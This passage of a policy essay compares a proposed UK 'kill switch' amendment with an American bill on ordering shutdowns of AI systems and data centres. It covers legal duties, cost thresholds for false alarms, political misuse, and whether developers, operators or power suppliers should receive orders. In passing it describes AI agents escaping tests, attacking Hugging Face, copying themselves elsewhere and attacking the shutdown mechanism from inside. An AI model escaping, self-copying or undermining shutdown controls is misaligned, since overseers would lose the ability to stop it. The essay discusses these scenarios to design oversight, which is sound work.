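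His clause appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. Ministers would still have to make those regulations before the power existed. To use it, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

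1. Something has compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system.
2. An AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause would require more preparation than the American bill. Data-centre operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to comply, maintain secure channels for receiving a direction, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. Failing to meet these duties could bring up to two years in prison. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction.

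| Question | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order? | The company running the AI system | A data-centre operator or AI provider |
| Does it reach a model used only by its developer? | Unclear | Yes, through the data centre |
| Does it reach an agent that escapes a test? | Unclear | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| Does it reach training? | Not named | Readiness duties name it; a data-centre shutdown would stop it |
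| What penalties apply? | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Prison or a fine for failing in readiness duties |

The British wording also has problems. It makes breaching the preparation duties a criminal offence, but not disobeying a shutdown direction. If ministers suspected that offence, the regulations could let them close premises or turn systems off. The operator could then ask the High Court for relief, including compensation. But the revised clause adds a paragraph on penalties without updating the cross-references that follow, so the safeguard on notice and court relief refers to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers.

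The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to eliminating a model worldwide, but a weaker one to the amendment, which covers emergencies in which stopping a British data centre or cutting off a British service might limit the damage.

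UK ministers preferred other powers to a shutdown order. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the government proposed directions that could require certain organisations to remove, disable or stop using a supplier's products on national security grounds. Such a direction could, for example, make an energy company stop using a risky AI service. But it would apply to the customer, who must be given a reasonable time to comply, and the model would keep running for everyone else.

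Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled a further amendment, meant to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such information would help a minister decide when to order a shutdown, but the power to gather it does not include the power to order one. There is no sign that the Lords had added Clement-Jones's clause by December.

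### Why a company's own decision may not be enough

A company that delays a shutdown keeps its chips working, while outsiders may bear the harm, as Hugging Face did. A public official would lose no revenue by ordering a shutdown, but may hesitate for other reasons, such as the economic effect or a wish to stay ahead of a rival country.

Speed is a fairly weak argument for letting the government order a shutdown. Engineers can pause a job in seconds, whereas the American procedure requires a formal determination and consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order saves time only if the company is unwilling to act or the government knows something the company does not. The government is less likely to know more than the company because companies have 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a covered incident,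 its report could have reached Homeland Security as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face.

A clear legal power could still prevent arguments during an emergency about who may decide. Clement-Jones says the British government lacks one. He also wants the means of stopping a system to be "democratically accountable", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

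The most practical benefit is a tested ability to shut down, which would help even if no minister ever issued an order. The British clause requires regular exercises, while the American bill requires the ability to shut down but no exercises. A document on the UK Parliament's website had already criticised the British bill for lacking an adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems.

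### Objections and replies

A false alarm that stopped a site the size of New Carlisle for seven days, the time reconsideration may take, would cost about $150 million in idle capital, not counting harm to customers. If an order costs C and would prevent harm H, it is worthwhile only when the probability that the danger is real exceeds C/H. Assuming a harm of $10 billion, the threshold for the week-long stop is 1.5 per cent. Cutting the site's outside connections for an hour would cost at most about $0.9 million in idle capital, so its threshold is about 1 in 11,000.

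The main argument for graduated orders is that an official can isolate a system on weak evidence, then require much better evidence before shutting it down for days. The calculation also depends on whether the order works. If the model has already copied itself elsewhere, H includes only the harm that a local stop would still prevent, which may be small.

A shutdown can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic points out that businesses using a model would need another one ready to take over. A direction to close a whole data centre would also stop any hospital records system running there. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping critical services in separate halls with their own power, cooling and network connections. A hospital that depends on the dangerous model itself would still need a manual procedure or a different model, since an earlier version of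 the same one may share the fault. The American bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not repeat this requirement in the section on emergency orders.

An attacker might use the shutdown mechanism as a weapon. In the Commons debate, the chair of Parliament's national security committee said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A remote switch for data centres would be an equally attractive target, and someone who forged an order could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. The American bill avoids a central switch by leaving the company to carry out the order, but staff should still confirm each order through a second channel. An AI agent could also attack the mechanism from inside, so the mechanism's controls need to be on systems that no agent can reach.

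Companies might respond to a national shutdown order by building their next site in another country and quickly copying a model's weights there. They cannot move an existing gigawatt site, however, and a new one needs land, chips and a grid connection. A national order is therefore most effective in a country that already hosts much of the computing. This gives the United States more leverage than Britain, which depends on computing elsewhere. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Agreements between governments to honour each other's emergency orders would make it harder to avoid an order by moving, but they would have to include the countries where companies would otherwise build.

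Thierer also thinks officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. The Hugging Face case supports him, since OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until the attack was over. He fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and then stop competing to be safer. Regulators could reduce that risk by judging companies on how they perform in surprise drills instead of on paperwork. No one has tested either prediction, because no such law is in force.

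Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. A minister could call an ordinary failure an emergency to punish a company or help its rival. But governments already use this kind of power over access. TechRepublic reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the shutdown of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds. In the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, described the Fable 5 decision more narrowly, as withdrawing access from foreign nationals. Neither account gives the legal basis. Rejecting a shutdown law would therefore not stop governments from interfering with models, and a law with published conditions could make misuse easier to challenge.

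The safeguards in both proposals are too weak for that purpose. In the American bill, the Secretary who issued the order also decides the first appeal, and can reject it by doing nothing. Non-public information that the company submits is exempt from freedom of information laws, although the Secretary must report to Congress. In the British clause, the same minister decides whether there is an emergency and orders the shutdown. A stronger design would let the order take effect at once but expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge with independent technical advice confirmed it.

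### Developer, data-centre operator or electricity supplier

The best recipient of an order depends on what each party knows and controls.

| Recipient | What it can know | What it can stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which models are running, where its copies are and which credentials they hold | One job, one model or all its models | Stolen copies, and programs left on outside systems |
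| Data-centre operator | Which customer uses which racks, and often the job schedule and network traffic | A customer's machines, a hall or the whole site | Copies at other companies' sites |
| Electricity supplier | The site's total power draw | The site's grid supply | Whatever the backup generators can power |

The developer can act most precisely, so it should normally receive the order first. If it refuses or has lost control of its systems, the data-centre operator is the natural fallback, provided it knows which machines to stop. The American bill would cover a cloud company that sells access to a large model and earns enough from it, but probably not one that only rents out machines. The British clause would cover both.

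An order to the operator would work better if the regulator already knew how the site was divided among customers. The British bill's basic registration duty would not provide that information. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan says the required information is key details such as names and addresses. A regulator with only those details might have to shut down a whole building to be sure of stopping one customer's job.

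The electricity supplier is the worst placed to decide on a shutdown, because it cannot tell a dangerous job from a harmless one. It can still help as a last resort by cutting the power, if the operator has lost control of the building and engineers can also disconnect the backup supply. It needs advance warning of any planned shutdown of a large site, even though the order goes to someone else.
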